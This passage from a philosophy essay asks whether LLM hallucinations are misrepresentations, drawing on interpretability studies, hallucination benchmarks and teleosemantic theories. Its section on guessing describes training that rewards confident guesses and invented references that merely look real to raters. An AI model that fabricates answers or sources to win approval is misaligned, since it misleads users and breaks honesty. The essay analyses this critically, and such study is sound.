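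But the neurons they found were not unique. Of 22 H-neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons the method had left out, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave only partly overlapping sets. It is more accurate to say that many neurons carry the signal and the method picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily.

Turning the H-neurons off did not make the models more accurate. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, and the medical version's on biomedical questions fell from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent. This need not contradict the earlier result. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers when they sorted the responses, and if they did the same here, a model that guessed less would have lost accuracy by refusing questions it used to get right by luck. The drops were also small. Turning off random neurons from the same layers lowered trivia accuracy to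 48.2 per cent, so interfering with almost any neurons may account for much of the drop on trivia.

### The right answer inside and a false one outside

A model can carry a signal that its answer is probably wrong without carrying the right answer. To test whether models also carry the right answer, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), asked three open-weight models factual questions without letting them search for information. They collected many candidate answers to each question and scored them in two ways. One score used the probability that the model gave each answer, and the other used a classifier trained to judge answers from the model's internal activity.

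They measure knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. On average, the internal score ranked 40 per cent more pairs correctly than the model's probabilities did. If the probabilities ranked 50 out of 100 pairs correctly, an internal score with that advantage would rank 70 correctly. For some questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

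This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that generation is harder than classification. A person may fail to remember an actor's name but immediately pick it out of a list. Similarly, the classifier in the study only had to recognize the right answer once the researchers had supplied it. So the results don't show that the model already contained a finished answer and that a later step replaced it with a false one.

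The classifier also learned from answers that people or programs had labelled as right or wrong, and it may have relied on cues that the model does not use. Determining whether an internal state represents the answer requires further evidence. The models had fewer than 10 billion weights, so the size of the gap may differ in the largest models.

### How often do current models hallucinate?

Rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same model. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its academic references and GPT-4 invented 18 per cent. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study that gives about 40 and 28.6 per cent for the same two models. GPT-4 had the lower rate in both studies, but the gap was much larger in the first.

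The website Live in the Future reports results for a more recent model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, the model answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time, and had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not get right, which is why the two figures can add up to more than 100. Of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly (86 per cent of the other 43), and left about 6 unanswered. The table compares GPT-5.5 with an imaginary, more cautious model that answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly and abstains on the other 40.

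| Measure, per 100 questions | GPT-5.5 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 20% |
| Score, with 3 points off for each wrong answer | −54 | +20 |

GPT-5.5 scores best on accuracy alone, but with the 3-point penalty it would have scored higher by answering nothing. We would expect this pattern if developers train models for tests that don't penalize guessing, but a single model's score can't show that this was the cause. People often ask about things much better known than the subjects of a difficult test, so the 86 per cent figure doesn't mean that the model is wrong in most conversations.

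Hallucination rates also depend on whether a study counts whole answers or individual claims. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. If a model writes biographies of 50 claims each, and each claim has an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, 1 claim in 100 will be false on average, but about 4 in 10 biographies will contain at least one error.

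## Is a hallucination a failure of function?

When a language model makes up a false birthday for Adam Kalai, it may be doing what training selected it to do. On a teleosemantic theory, whether it has misrepresented anything depends on the functions of its states and outputs. In a chatbot, those functions could come from pre-training, post-training or both.

### Predicting the next token

Suppose that 100 passages in the training text state how much of their brain people use. Of these, 80 repeat the myth that it is 10 per cent, and 20 correctly give virtually all of it. If we treat each answer as a single token, the loss on a passage is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the answer in that passage. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.8 and the truth 0.2 has an average loss of

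−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.8 and the myth 0.2 has an average loss of about 1.33, so gradient descent would change its weights until it favoured the myth. If the model's only function is to predict text, repeating the myth is a success.

The invented birthday isn't a failure of prediction either, since a model that has never seen the date can do no better than treat every day as equally likely. The false sentence appears because the program that runs the model has to pick a date and happens to pick 3 July. Other hallucinations are failures of prediction. A model that gave the wrong date for Einstein's birthday, for example, would be assigning a low probability to a date that appears many times in its training text.

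The philosopher Fintan Mallory has applied teleosemantics to word embeddings, a much simpler product of this kind of training, in work introduced by Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*. Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, trains a small network to predict missing words from the words around them. Some of the network's weights then serve as a list of numbers for each word, called its *embedding*, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Mallory treats embeddings as both descriptive and directive, like the beaver's splash, which indicates danger and gets other beavers to dive. An embedding describes how people use a word in the training text, and it directs the next layer to make certain neighbouring words more probable. On this analysis, the embedding for "Einstein" can be wrong about which words appear near it, or can fail to produce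 the right predictions, but neither error depends on when Einstein was actually born.

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that prediction is a task about relations between words and not about the world, though he has since changed his position. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supports the argument with an imaginary language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on a large body of text in this language would probably learn to predict the text very well. The example shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee content about the world, but it leaves open whether training on English can supply such content. Similarly, a network could learn to sort meaningless patterns into two arbitrary groups, but that is no reason to deny that a different network represents dogs.

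In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière answer Butlin's worry by distinguishing a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from the *ultimate* functions it may perform by doing so. They suggest, more tentatively than in their argument about post-training, that prediction alone can select for states that track the world. There are far more possible descriptions than states of affairs to describe. Suppose a body of text expresses each of 1,000 facts in 500 ways. Memorizing every sentence would take 500,000 entries, but learning the facts and the ways of expressing them separately would take about 1,500. A network with limited capacity therefore does better if it has states that correspond to the facts. Their clearest example is the network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves, and they expect such cases mainly in limited domains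 with fixed rules.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also allows that models that receive only text could have content about the world. But it holds that a match between a model's internal structure and the structure of something in the world is not enough to give the model such content.

Othello is a convenient example because the lists of moves never disagree with the game. Ordinary writing sometimes disagrees with the world, and the loss then rewards predicting the text. The toy classifier's 50 mistakes on dogs and cats were evidence for "dog" over "dog texture", because its labels recorded the animal. In pre-training, the label is the next word that somebody wrote. A state that followed the facts about the brain would predict the wrong word in 80 of the 100 passages, so those mistakes are evidence for "what people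 write" as the content.

A model's states could still have content about the world where writers are mostly right. If a state helps a model predict "Paris" after "the capital of France is", it does so partly because Paris is the capital, which is why people wrote it. Facts about the brain don't similarly explain why a state helps a model predict the myth about it. After pre-training, a model could therefore have states that represent the world on some topics and only what people write on others.

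### Feedback for truthfulness

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more direct argument, based on post-training. They hold that a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training kept it because it carried that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the training text, and their writing reflects that world. All of a model's links to the world pass through other people, as do a modern reader's links to Aristotle.

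For the second condition, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose only by which has more truths and fewer falsehoods. The developers then use a method called *Direct Preference Optimization*, which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Let a be the preferred answer and b the rejected one. Let P(a) be the probability that the model now gives to a, and P₀(a) the probability that it gave before this training, and similarly for b. Leaving out a constant that controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour, the loss is

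−ln σ( ln[P(a)/P₀(a)] − ln[P(b)/P₀(b)] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

If the judges always choose the truer answer, training will tend to keep the internal states that help the model produce true answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant parts of the world. A false answer then falls short of a standard that depends on how things are, not just on how people write. So a model that hallucinates can misrepresent the world. Its states can have this function even if they rarely fulfil it, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although very few do.

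They think the same holds for other aims of post-training, such as helpfulness. Instructions for repairing a boiler are helpful only if the boiler works afterwards, however they sound. But they limit their claim to domains where the feedback emphasized accuracy. If judges checked answers about medicine but not birthdays, a false answer about a drug would be a clearer case of misrepresentation than a false birthday, unless the model used the same states to produce both.

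Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, determined whether a model has content. Models could already produce impressive text before fine-tuning, and their performance is why people wonder whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might have none.

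This seems right, since a small physical change, such as an official stamp on a sheet of paper, can greatly change what a thing is for. But a harder version of the objection concerns states that formed in pre-training and that post-training left almost unchanged. Post-training could give these states a new function only by *keeping* them, as with the swamp-network whose weights stay the same because every gradient is zero. Anyone who doubts that the swamp-network can gain functions this way should equally doubt that a model gains them in a short final stage of training.

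### The world or the raters' beliefs?

Real raters, unlike the judges in this argument, don't always prefer the truer answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines the teleosemantic case for content about the world and concludes that current models have trouble meeting its condition on selection history. According to the paper, the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in annotations of model outputs. The paper also argues that a system can be competent in matters that concern the world, at least when it comes to understanding, without having states directed at the world, so it doesn't infer that these models are incompetent.

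The preference formula gives this view some support, because the formula depends on which answer the raters chose, not on whether that answer is true. Suppose raters see 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer. They choose the true answer in 950 pairs and a popular falsehood, such as the myth about the brain, in the other 50. A state that tracked the truth would match the raters' choices in 950 pairs, while one that tracked their beliefs would match them in all 1,000. If a network can develop either kind of state, training will favour the one that tracks the raters' beliefs.

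But the same argument would apply to the dog classifier. Its annotators wrote "dog" because they believed that a picture showed a dog, so the labels also followed their beliefs, mistakes included. If that makes the raters' beliefs the content of a chatbot's answers, then the classifier's output "dog" should mean that an annotator would think the picture showed a dog. By the same reasoning, a child who learns the word from her parents' corrections would be learning about their opinions. It is more natural to treat the beliefs as a means of recording the facts. Developers use raters' beliefs this way when they ask for true answers and discard a rating after finding that the rater endorsed a myth. The purpose of the ratings therefore favours Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of the output. Purpose helps much less in settling the content of states in the middle of the network, as was the case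 with the texture unit.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection and asks what it selects for. A frog whose visual system errs too often will starve, so the animal that has the states is also harmed by their errors. By contrast, a rater compares a model's answer with her own beliefs, and training receives only a number. The rater is in contact with the world, and the model has to match her judgements. Cojocariu therefore writes that the model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also stresses this dependence and adds that the people who supply the text and the feedback can easily distort the truth.

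A trained sniffer dog shows that a system can represent the world even when its rewards depend on someone else's judgment. The dog gets its biscuit when its handler thinks it has found drugs, and it has nothing to gain from the drugs. Its alert still represents drugs rather than the handler's opinion. Cojocariu would presumably answer that the dog can smell the suitcase, whereas the model has never encountered anything it writes about. That is a fair difference, but it concerns the model's input rather than who rewards it.

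Cojocariu makes a similar point about input by comparing the frog's fly detector with a model's states. The detector stops responding when the fly leaves, because the fly itself controls it. Fires may be among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire switches the model's states on and off. He compares the model to a map drawn from other maps. The comparison is apt, but a copied map still represents the coast, and it is wrong about the coast if the copyist leaves out a bay.

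He also imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without a suit would kill them. The model continues to recommend stepping outside for fresh air until it learns from text the settlers have written. Cojocariu concludes that its states follow text about a world and not the world itself. But a teleosemanticist can say that the model got its content on Earth and now gives dangerously false advice. The bacterium beside the bar magnet doesn't update its internal magnets either, and that is usually taken as a case of misrepresentation.

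His objection is weakest when the reward depends on the result itself and not on a rater's judgment. For example, a developer can reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, and whether the program passes doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems that learn from images, language and a robot's movements together, so that training keeps some states because they lead to successful action. Training includes no such test for most of what a chatbot asserts about history or birthdays.

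The table applies these views to two answers about the brain, on the assumption that most of the raters believe the myth.

| View | "10 per cent", which raters approve | "Virtually all of it", which raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is the only function | Success, because most passages continue this way | Poor prediction |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: feedback for truth gives content about the world | Misrepresentation | Accurate |
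| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*: content is human belief | Accurate about what people believe | Misrepresentation |
| Cojocariu: only the raters have a link to the world of their own | The raters are wrong; the model has no such content to be wrong about | The raters are wrong; the model still has no such content |

Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on the first answer needs a qualification, because their toy example assumes perfect judges. If nearly all of the raters believe the myth, training never rewarded the model for getting this fact right, and the example no longer applies directly. The content then has to come from the wider task of giving true answers and from states that helped with other questions. Similarly, if a student learns history from a good teacher with one mistaken belief and repeats the mistake, the student's belief is false because it is about the past rather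 than about what the teacher thinks.

### When training rewards a guess

Many tests give points for a correct guess and none for a wrong one or for declining to answer. Suppose developers use that rule in training, on 1,000 questions for which a model's best guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right. The model guesses every time and gets 200 right. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer changes the weights in proportion to its reward. The 800 wrong answers therefore have no effect on the weights, while the 200 right ones strengthen the model's habit of guessing.

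The false guesses are like the vervets' false alarms. The habit exists because some of the guesses were true, and the rule allowed for wrong ones. On Millikan's or Papineau's theory, the model therefore misrepresents Kalai's birthday without malfunctioning. The reward depended on the answer being true, much as the benefit of the vervets' calls depended on an eagle being there. The claim that training encourages guessing therefore helps explain why the false answers are misrepresentations, rather than excusing them.

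A guess can be the best one available and still be incorrect. A quiz contestant who guesses Lima when the answer is Quito has answered wrongly, even if guessing was the right strategy. The model's guess has a further fault, which is that it is usually stated without qualification. Some internal state may carry the information that the answer is probably wrong, but the reader has no warning if the wording doesn't reflect this.

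If the reward goes to answers that *look* right, the comparison with alarm calls fails, because an invented court case that satisfies a rater helps to reinforce the habit of supplying references, whereas a false alarm never helped a vervet. Suppose raters approve 40 per cent of answers without references, 90 per cent of those with invented references, and all of those with real ones. An invented reference then raises approval by 50 percentage points, and a real one raises it by only another 10. Training would therefore strengthen the habit mainly because of how references look.

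An invented reference that is rewarded for looking real resembles the hoverfly's wasp-like stripes, which perform their function when a bird mistakes the fly for a wasp. Millikan's theory requires the producer and consumer of a representation to cooperate, but the hoverfly and the bird have no shared interest that would lead them to do so. If training had rewarded references only for their appearance, it would be hard to say that the model failed to perform its function when it invented one. In practice, raters sometimes check references and often know the subject, so the same model may have both the function of producing accurate references and the function of producing convincing ones.

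A hallucination that starts with a familiar name is different because a particular mechanism seems to go wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. Whether its features for familiar names misrepresented anything depends on their function. If they represent that a name is familiar, they were accurate, because Karpathy's name was familiar, but if they represent that the model can answer the question, they were false.

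Neander's and Millikan's theories differ here much as they do about the frog. The features respond to names, which on Neander's theory favours counting them as accurate. On Millikan's consumer-based theory, their content depends on what the suppressed refusal mechanism needed. Suppressing a refusal helps only when the model has an answer to give, so on this theory the model wrongly treated a question about a familiar person as one it could answer. This error differs from a rewarded guess because a state that should have held the model back failed to, and the guess itself may not have been rewarded.

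Even so, it isn't clearly a malfunction in the strict sense. The features may have responded to Karpathy just as they did to names in training, where familiarity was a good enough sign that an answer was available. When the researchers forced the same features on for the invented "Michael Batkin", they were wrong on either reading, but the cause was outside interference. A clearer malfunction would need damage. Suppose an engineer rounds a model's weights to save memory and breaks the mechanism that made it decline certain questions, so that it now invents answers to them. The mechanism did its job in training but no longer does because it is itself defective, like the damaged frog that snaps at a hand.

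### A false sentence and a false state

If a station's automatic system announces "The train at platform 2 is for Leeds" when the train there is for York, the announcement is false even if the system has no beliefs. Similarly, when a model outputs "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", the sentence can be false whatever the model's own states represent.

Grindrod uses Millikan's account of public language to explain how a model's words could have meaning. On this account, people continue to copy a word or a grammatical form partly because it has effects that suit both speakers and hearers. Producing those effects is what Millikan calls its *stabilizing function*. The function of a declarative sentence is to produce a true belief in the hearer, and it depends on a correspondence between sentences and states of affairs, which gives the sentence its truth condition. The function comes from the history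 of the words, so a sentence can have it without an accompanying thought, and can still have it when it fails to produce a true belief.

The function still has to help explain why someone or something reproduced the words. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand hasn't used the sentence, because the sentence's meaning had nothing to do with the ant's path. According to Grindrod, a language model is different because pre-training made it sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word where they did. He says this isn't true of a simple program that picks each word using only the one before, because it captures too little about why people use words.

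The simple program doesn't seem to fail completely. It puts "of" after "out" because people often wrote "of" there, and they did so because of what the phrase does for them. It seems to differ from a large model only in degree. Grindrod notes that the function explains a model's words through a huge analysis of past usage, which is unlike the human case. But his main conclusion doesn't depend on an exact boundary. Even a photocopy of a false sentence is false, and a model has a much richer link to past usage than a photocopier does.

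On this view, every false declarative sentence, including a hallucinated one, fails to perform a function that such sentences have acquired through the history of English. This doesn't settle whether the *model* has failed. A model that is good at predicting popular myths may produce false sentences by performing its own function perfectly, just as a working photocopier accurately copies a misprinted timetable.

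The distinction also makes the belief-based view in the table less strange. On that view, a model can misrepresent even when it gives the correct answer about the brain. But that verdict applies to the model's internal states, and a defender can add that the sentence on the screen is true. When a model repeats the myth, its state may match what people believe even though its sentence is false.

Names need separate treatment, because a false birthday must be about a particular person. Grindrod borrows an idea from Gareth Evans, who held that a community shares a body of information for each name it uses. Some people, whom Evans calls producers, know the bearer and can add to the information. Others, the consumers, rely on what the producers have supplied when they use the name. (Millikan uses the same two terms for mechanisms.) The information can be about a person without being true of them.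 A model can therefore use Kalai's name as a consumer, without any acquaintance with him, and the false date it gives is about him.

Consumers can occasionally change the shared information, as an influential historian might by spreading a falsehood about Aristotle. Grindrod allows that models could do this if they became influential enough. If thousands of websites copied 3 July from a chatbot, the date would become part of the information people associate with Kalai, and later models would learn to predict it even though it was still false.

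Invented people and court cases have no producers, because there was never anyone to meet or any judgment to read. On one traditional view, "Michael Batkin plays chess" is false because there is no such person. On another, a sentence with an empty name is neither true nor false. The usual definition of hallucination requires a false statement, so the second view would exclude some standard examples. The claim that an invented case *exists* is false on both views, and citing a case in a legal brief normally implies that it exists.

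### Meaningless, or indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers reject the assumption that a hallucination is false. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless. If they are right, a model that gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July hasn't made a false statement, and a user who believes the output is reading a meaning into it that isn't there.

A common reason for this view is that meaningful speech seems to need an intention. Saul Kripke held that a speaker who uses a name must intend to refer to whatever earlier users referred to. A human speaker's intention also seems to settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. If a model writes that somebody walked to the bank, something has to settle whether this means a river or a business. Grindrod suggests that the answer need not lie in the speaker's mind, citing Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later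 events, such as how the conversation continues, can help fix what a word referred to. This may resolve the bank example, though it has the odd result that a sentence could lack a definite meaning until somebody replied to it.

A problem for the meaninglessness view is that it also applies to correct answers, so a model that names the right capital of France would not have stated a truth. Defenders of the view could still count hallucinations by how often readers would form false beliefs if they took the text at face value, which would leave the measured rates unchanged. But a teleosemanticist who accepts Millikan's account has less reason to hold this view, since Millikan designed that account to explain how words can have meanings without an intention behind each use.

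In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater accept that outputs can be false but object to calling the false ones hallucinations, because the word suggests that the model has misperceived something it was trying to report. They argue that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They call bullshit *hard* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and *soft* otherwise. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

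This describes pre-training well, since the loss in the brain example favoured the myth only because people had written it. It also fits a model that learned to supply references because raters liked how they looked. It fits less well where developers rewarded true answers and penalized false ones, because truth then affected which states training kept. A model may have no concern for truth in the way a person does, but teleosemantics doesn't require any. On most versions of the theory, frogs can be wrong about food even though they presumably have no concern for truth either.

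A false answer can be an error even if the model reached it by the same process as a true one. A vervet may also go through the same process when it calls at a cloud as when it calls at an eagle, but only the call at the cloud is false. So another argument for indifference fails, namely that we shouldn't describe false answers as errors in a model's process because the same process produces the true ones. Its premise is also only partly right, since studies of internal activity have found differences between many right and wrong answers.

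Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the whole language model as a model of something, as a set of equations can be a model of the climate. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers construct, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. Whether an invented court case is a defective output then depends on what the makers count as appropriate. It may be an excellent member of the class if anything that reads like competent legal writing belongs, but it falls outside the class if the makers admit only writing that cites real cases.

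## How could one tell from inside a network that a state misrepresents?

Researchers can record every number in a neural network as it runs and change any of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody has this kind of access to a brain. But a complete record of a network's activity would not show which of its states are wrong, because a state is wrong only relative to its content, which is not among the recorded numbers.

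### What a probe can find

The usual tool for reading internal states is a *probe*, a small classifier. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record a layer's activity for each input as a list of numbers, label each input for some property, and train the probe to predict the label from the numbers. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers, and a nonlinear probe adds another layer of calculation. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activity carries information about the property.

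A probe measures only how well a unit's activity predicts labels that the researchers chose. In the toy classifier, a probe on the texture unit could predict "dog" correctly for 950 of the thousand training pictures and "dog texture" correctly for all of them. Neither result shows whether the unit is wrong about the 25 textured cats.

Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right. The wearer's visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, but its states carry as much information about location as anyone else's. A probe trained on the wearer's brain activity could learn the flipped code and locate every object correctly.

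*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, by Wentworth and Petersen, argues that the same problem affects much of the research on how networks work internally. They imagine a neuron that fires at pictures of Halle Berry and also at a picture of an impersonator. We want to say that it has mistaken the impersonator for Berry, but the correlation fits "Berry or an impersonator" just as well. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some notions of information are less strict than Dretske's, so a state might carry information about Berry even if it sometimes occurs without her. A looser notion allows for error, but it doesn't exclude the impersonator from the content.

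Their other example is a network that removes noise from pictures. Suppose one pattern of its activity represents horses, but a picture of a cow at night activates it, and the network fills in a horse. A researcher looking for a pattern that is active if and only if a horse is present would reject this one. Or the researcher might call it *polysemantic*, meaning that it represents several different things, when it represents horses and is sometimes wrong.

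When a probe for horses outputs "horse" for a picture of a cow, the network's state may misrepresent the cow as a horse, the state may stand for a broader category than horses, or the probe may have misread a correct state. A better probe helps only with the third possibility.

Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training selected the activity for, not just what it does now. Wentworth adds that this may not be the right account of function, but it at least addresses the problem. A reader's comment on their discussion proposes a test that doesn't depend on the network's history. If the "horse" state leads to a confident prediction that a torch will reveal a horse, the state is wrong about the cow. If it leads to equal expectations of brown fur and of black and white patches, it may just mean "horse or cow at night". Researchers could try this on a network that predicts the next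 frame of a video, but not on the toy classifier, which predicts only the label.

### Removing and correcting information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests. By these criteria, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the activity could in principle misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation).

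Suppose BERT, an early language model, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check Information, she trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a layer's activity. To check Use, she removes the information about parts of speech, changing the rest of the activity as little as possible, and sees whether the model's judgements get worse. If they don't, the later layers were probably not using the information the probe found.

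To check Misrepresentation, she changes the activity for "waltzes" so that the later layers treat it as a noun. If the model now accepts the sentence, the original state was probably wrong and caused the mistake. Making the later layers treat a noun as a verb in a sentence that the model had judged correctly should produce a new mistake.

Harding counts a state as incorrect if the later layers, using it in the usual way, process the input as though it had a label that it lacks. This may happen because the earlier layers are faulty or because the kind of input has changed. She notes that theories like Neander's will usually deny that the state misrepresents when the cause is a change in input.

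These interventions identify errors only after somebody has said what the task is. Silencing the texture unit for the 25 textured cats makes the toy classifier label them "cat". This raises the number of right answers from 950 to 975 if the task is to label dogs, but lowers it from 1,000 to 975 if the task is to label the texture. Harding stipulates the task and a measure of how good each output is, so her test needs only the network's present behaviour. A teleosemanticist who wants to know whether the stipulated task is the right one still has to look at the training or the purpose of the labels.

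*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the Misrepresentation criterion. It argues that a general account of representation should not make representation relative to a task, and that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. A false state can lead to a right answer, for instance if a second mistake cancels the first. Harding allows for this, since she says only that incorrect processing *typically* makes performance worse. But it means a state may have been wrong even if correcting it doesn't improve the output.

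### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, and it learned to track the board. Each game was just a list of the squares played, so the network never received a board or the rules.

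The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. It had not simply memorized games, since a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network but about 26 per cent on the untrained one. Later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work on the same network if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. The first linear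 probes had failed because the players alternate, so a state that stands for "mine" occurs with black discs on one turn and white discs on the next.

An error rate of 1.7 per cent is about one square per board. The probe can't show whether the network misrepresented that square or the probe decoded it incorrectly. But since the network's top move was almost always legal, many of these mismatches were probably probe errors or involved squares that didn't affect the next move.

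To edit the internal board, Li and colleagues might choose the square E6, for example, and adjust the activity x until the probe's reading of that square changed from white to black. Each step of the adjustment was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures the gap between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. An attacker makes an adversarial example in much the same way, but adjusts the pixels. The researchers had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because those layers could still draw on unedited activity and partly restored the original board.

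Changing the colour of one disc changes which moves are legal. The researchers therefore compared the network's original and new predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The new predictions fitted better, so the internal board meets Harding's criterion of Use.

During such an edit, the network has a state that stands for a black disc on E6, although the moves have put a white one there, and it predicts moves that suit the false board. This is a very clear example of a false state that affects behaviour as expected. But Li and colleagues produced the error themselves, as a team at Anthropic did when it made Claude 3.5 Haiku treat an invented name as familiar. The experiment shows that the state *can* misrepresent, which is all that Harding's third criterion requires, but it doesn't identify any error that the network makes unaided.

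Such errors should be easier to find in a version of the network trained on championship games, since 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. For each illegal move, one could use a probe to check whether the move would have been legal on the internal board. If it usually would have been, the network's moves probably suited a board that it had represented incorrectly. If not, the mistake probably came later in the calculation.

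The result doesn't seem limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that the models learned similar internal features, which could be matched to the board without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

These tests all rely on the rules of Othello rather than the network's training history. The rules determine what is on each square after any list of moves. There are no comparable rules for most states in a chatbot.

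### Two faces wrongly treated as the same

Geiger and colleagues describe what a network does by finding a simpler algorithm that it implements. In their main example, the task for a child or a network is to determine whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If one pair is two squares and the other is two smiling faces, the answer is "yes", because both pairs match. If one pair is a square and a circle and the other is a smile and a frown, the answer is also "yes", because neither pair matches. If the pairs are two squares and a smile with a frown, the answer is "no", because only one pair matches.

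An obvious algorithm has three steps. It sets B₁ to 1 if the shapes match and 0 otherwise. It sets B₂ to 1 if the faces match and 0 otherwise. It then sets the answer C to 1, for "yes", if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and to 0 otherwise.

A network implements this algorithm if changing the network always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

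Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the result of running each one, and τ translates the network's activity into values of B₁, B₂ and C. This condition is stricter than a successful probe, because the network and the algorithm must also give matching results when a step is changed. Geiger and others had earlier found the algorithm in a trained network, but B₁ and B₂ did not correspond to separate groups of units. The researchers first had to rotate the space of possible activity in a layer so that the variables lined up with separate axes.

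Now suppose a network follows the algorithm except when the faces are a smile and a smirk. These faces differ, but they put the network into the state it is normally in when the faces match. Someone shows it these faces with a square and a circle.

| Step | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| B₁: do the shapes match? | 0 | 0 |
| B₂: do the faces match? | 0 | 1 |
| C: do both pairs show the same relation? | 1 | 0 |

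The network answers "no" when the right answer is "yes". To check whether B₂ is responsible, a researcher can run the network on a smile and a frown, copy the activity that corresponds to B₂, and insert it into the run with the smirk. If the answer changes to "yes", the mistake was in that part of the network. Geiger and colleagues think it natural to say that this part misrepresents the two inputs as being the same. But a right answer would not have shown that the state was right. If the network had also treated the square and the circle as a match, B₁ and B₂ would both have been 1 and the answer would have been "yes".

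The disjunction problem arises here too, with algorithms in place of causes, because another algorithm fits the network perfectly. In that algorithm, B₂ is 1 if the faces match *or* are a smile and a smirk. Strictly speaking, the network implements this algorithm and not the original one, and B₂ has the right value under it.

Geiger and colleagues suggest some reasons to prefer the original algorithm. It is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a network will do with new inputs, such as a pair of arrows. Also, if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the original algorithm describes what the corrections move the network towards.

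Simplicity is a good reason to reject "matching, or a smile and a smirk". It doesn't help us choose between "dog" and "dog texture", because neither is obviously simpler. The texture reading also has no exceptions, while the dog reading has 50.

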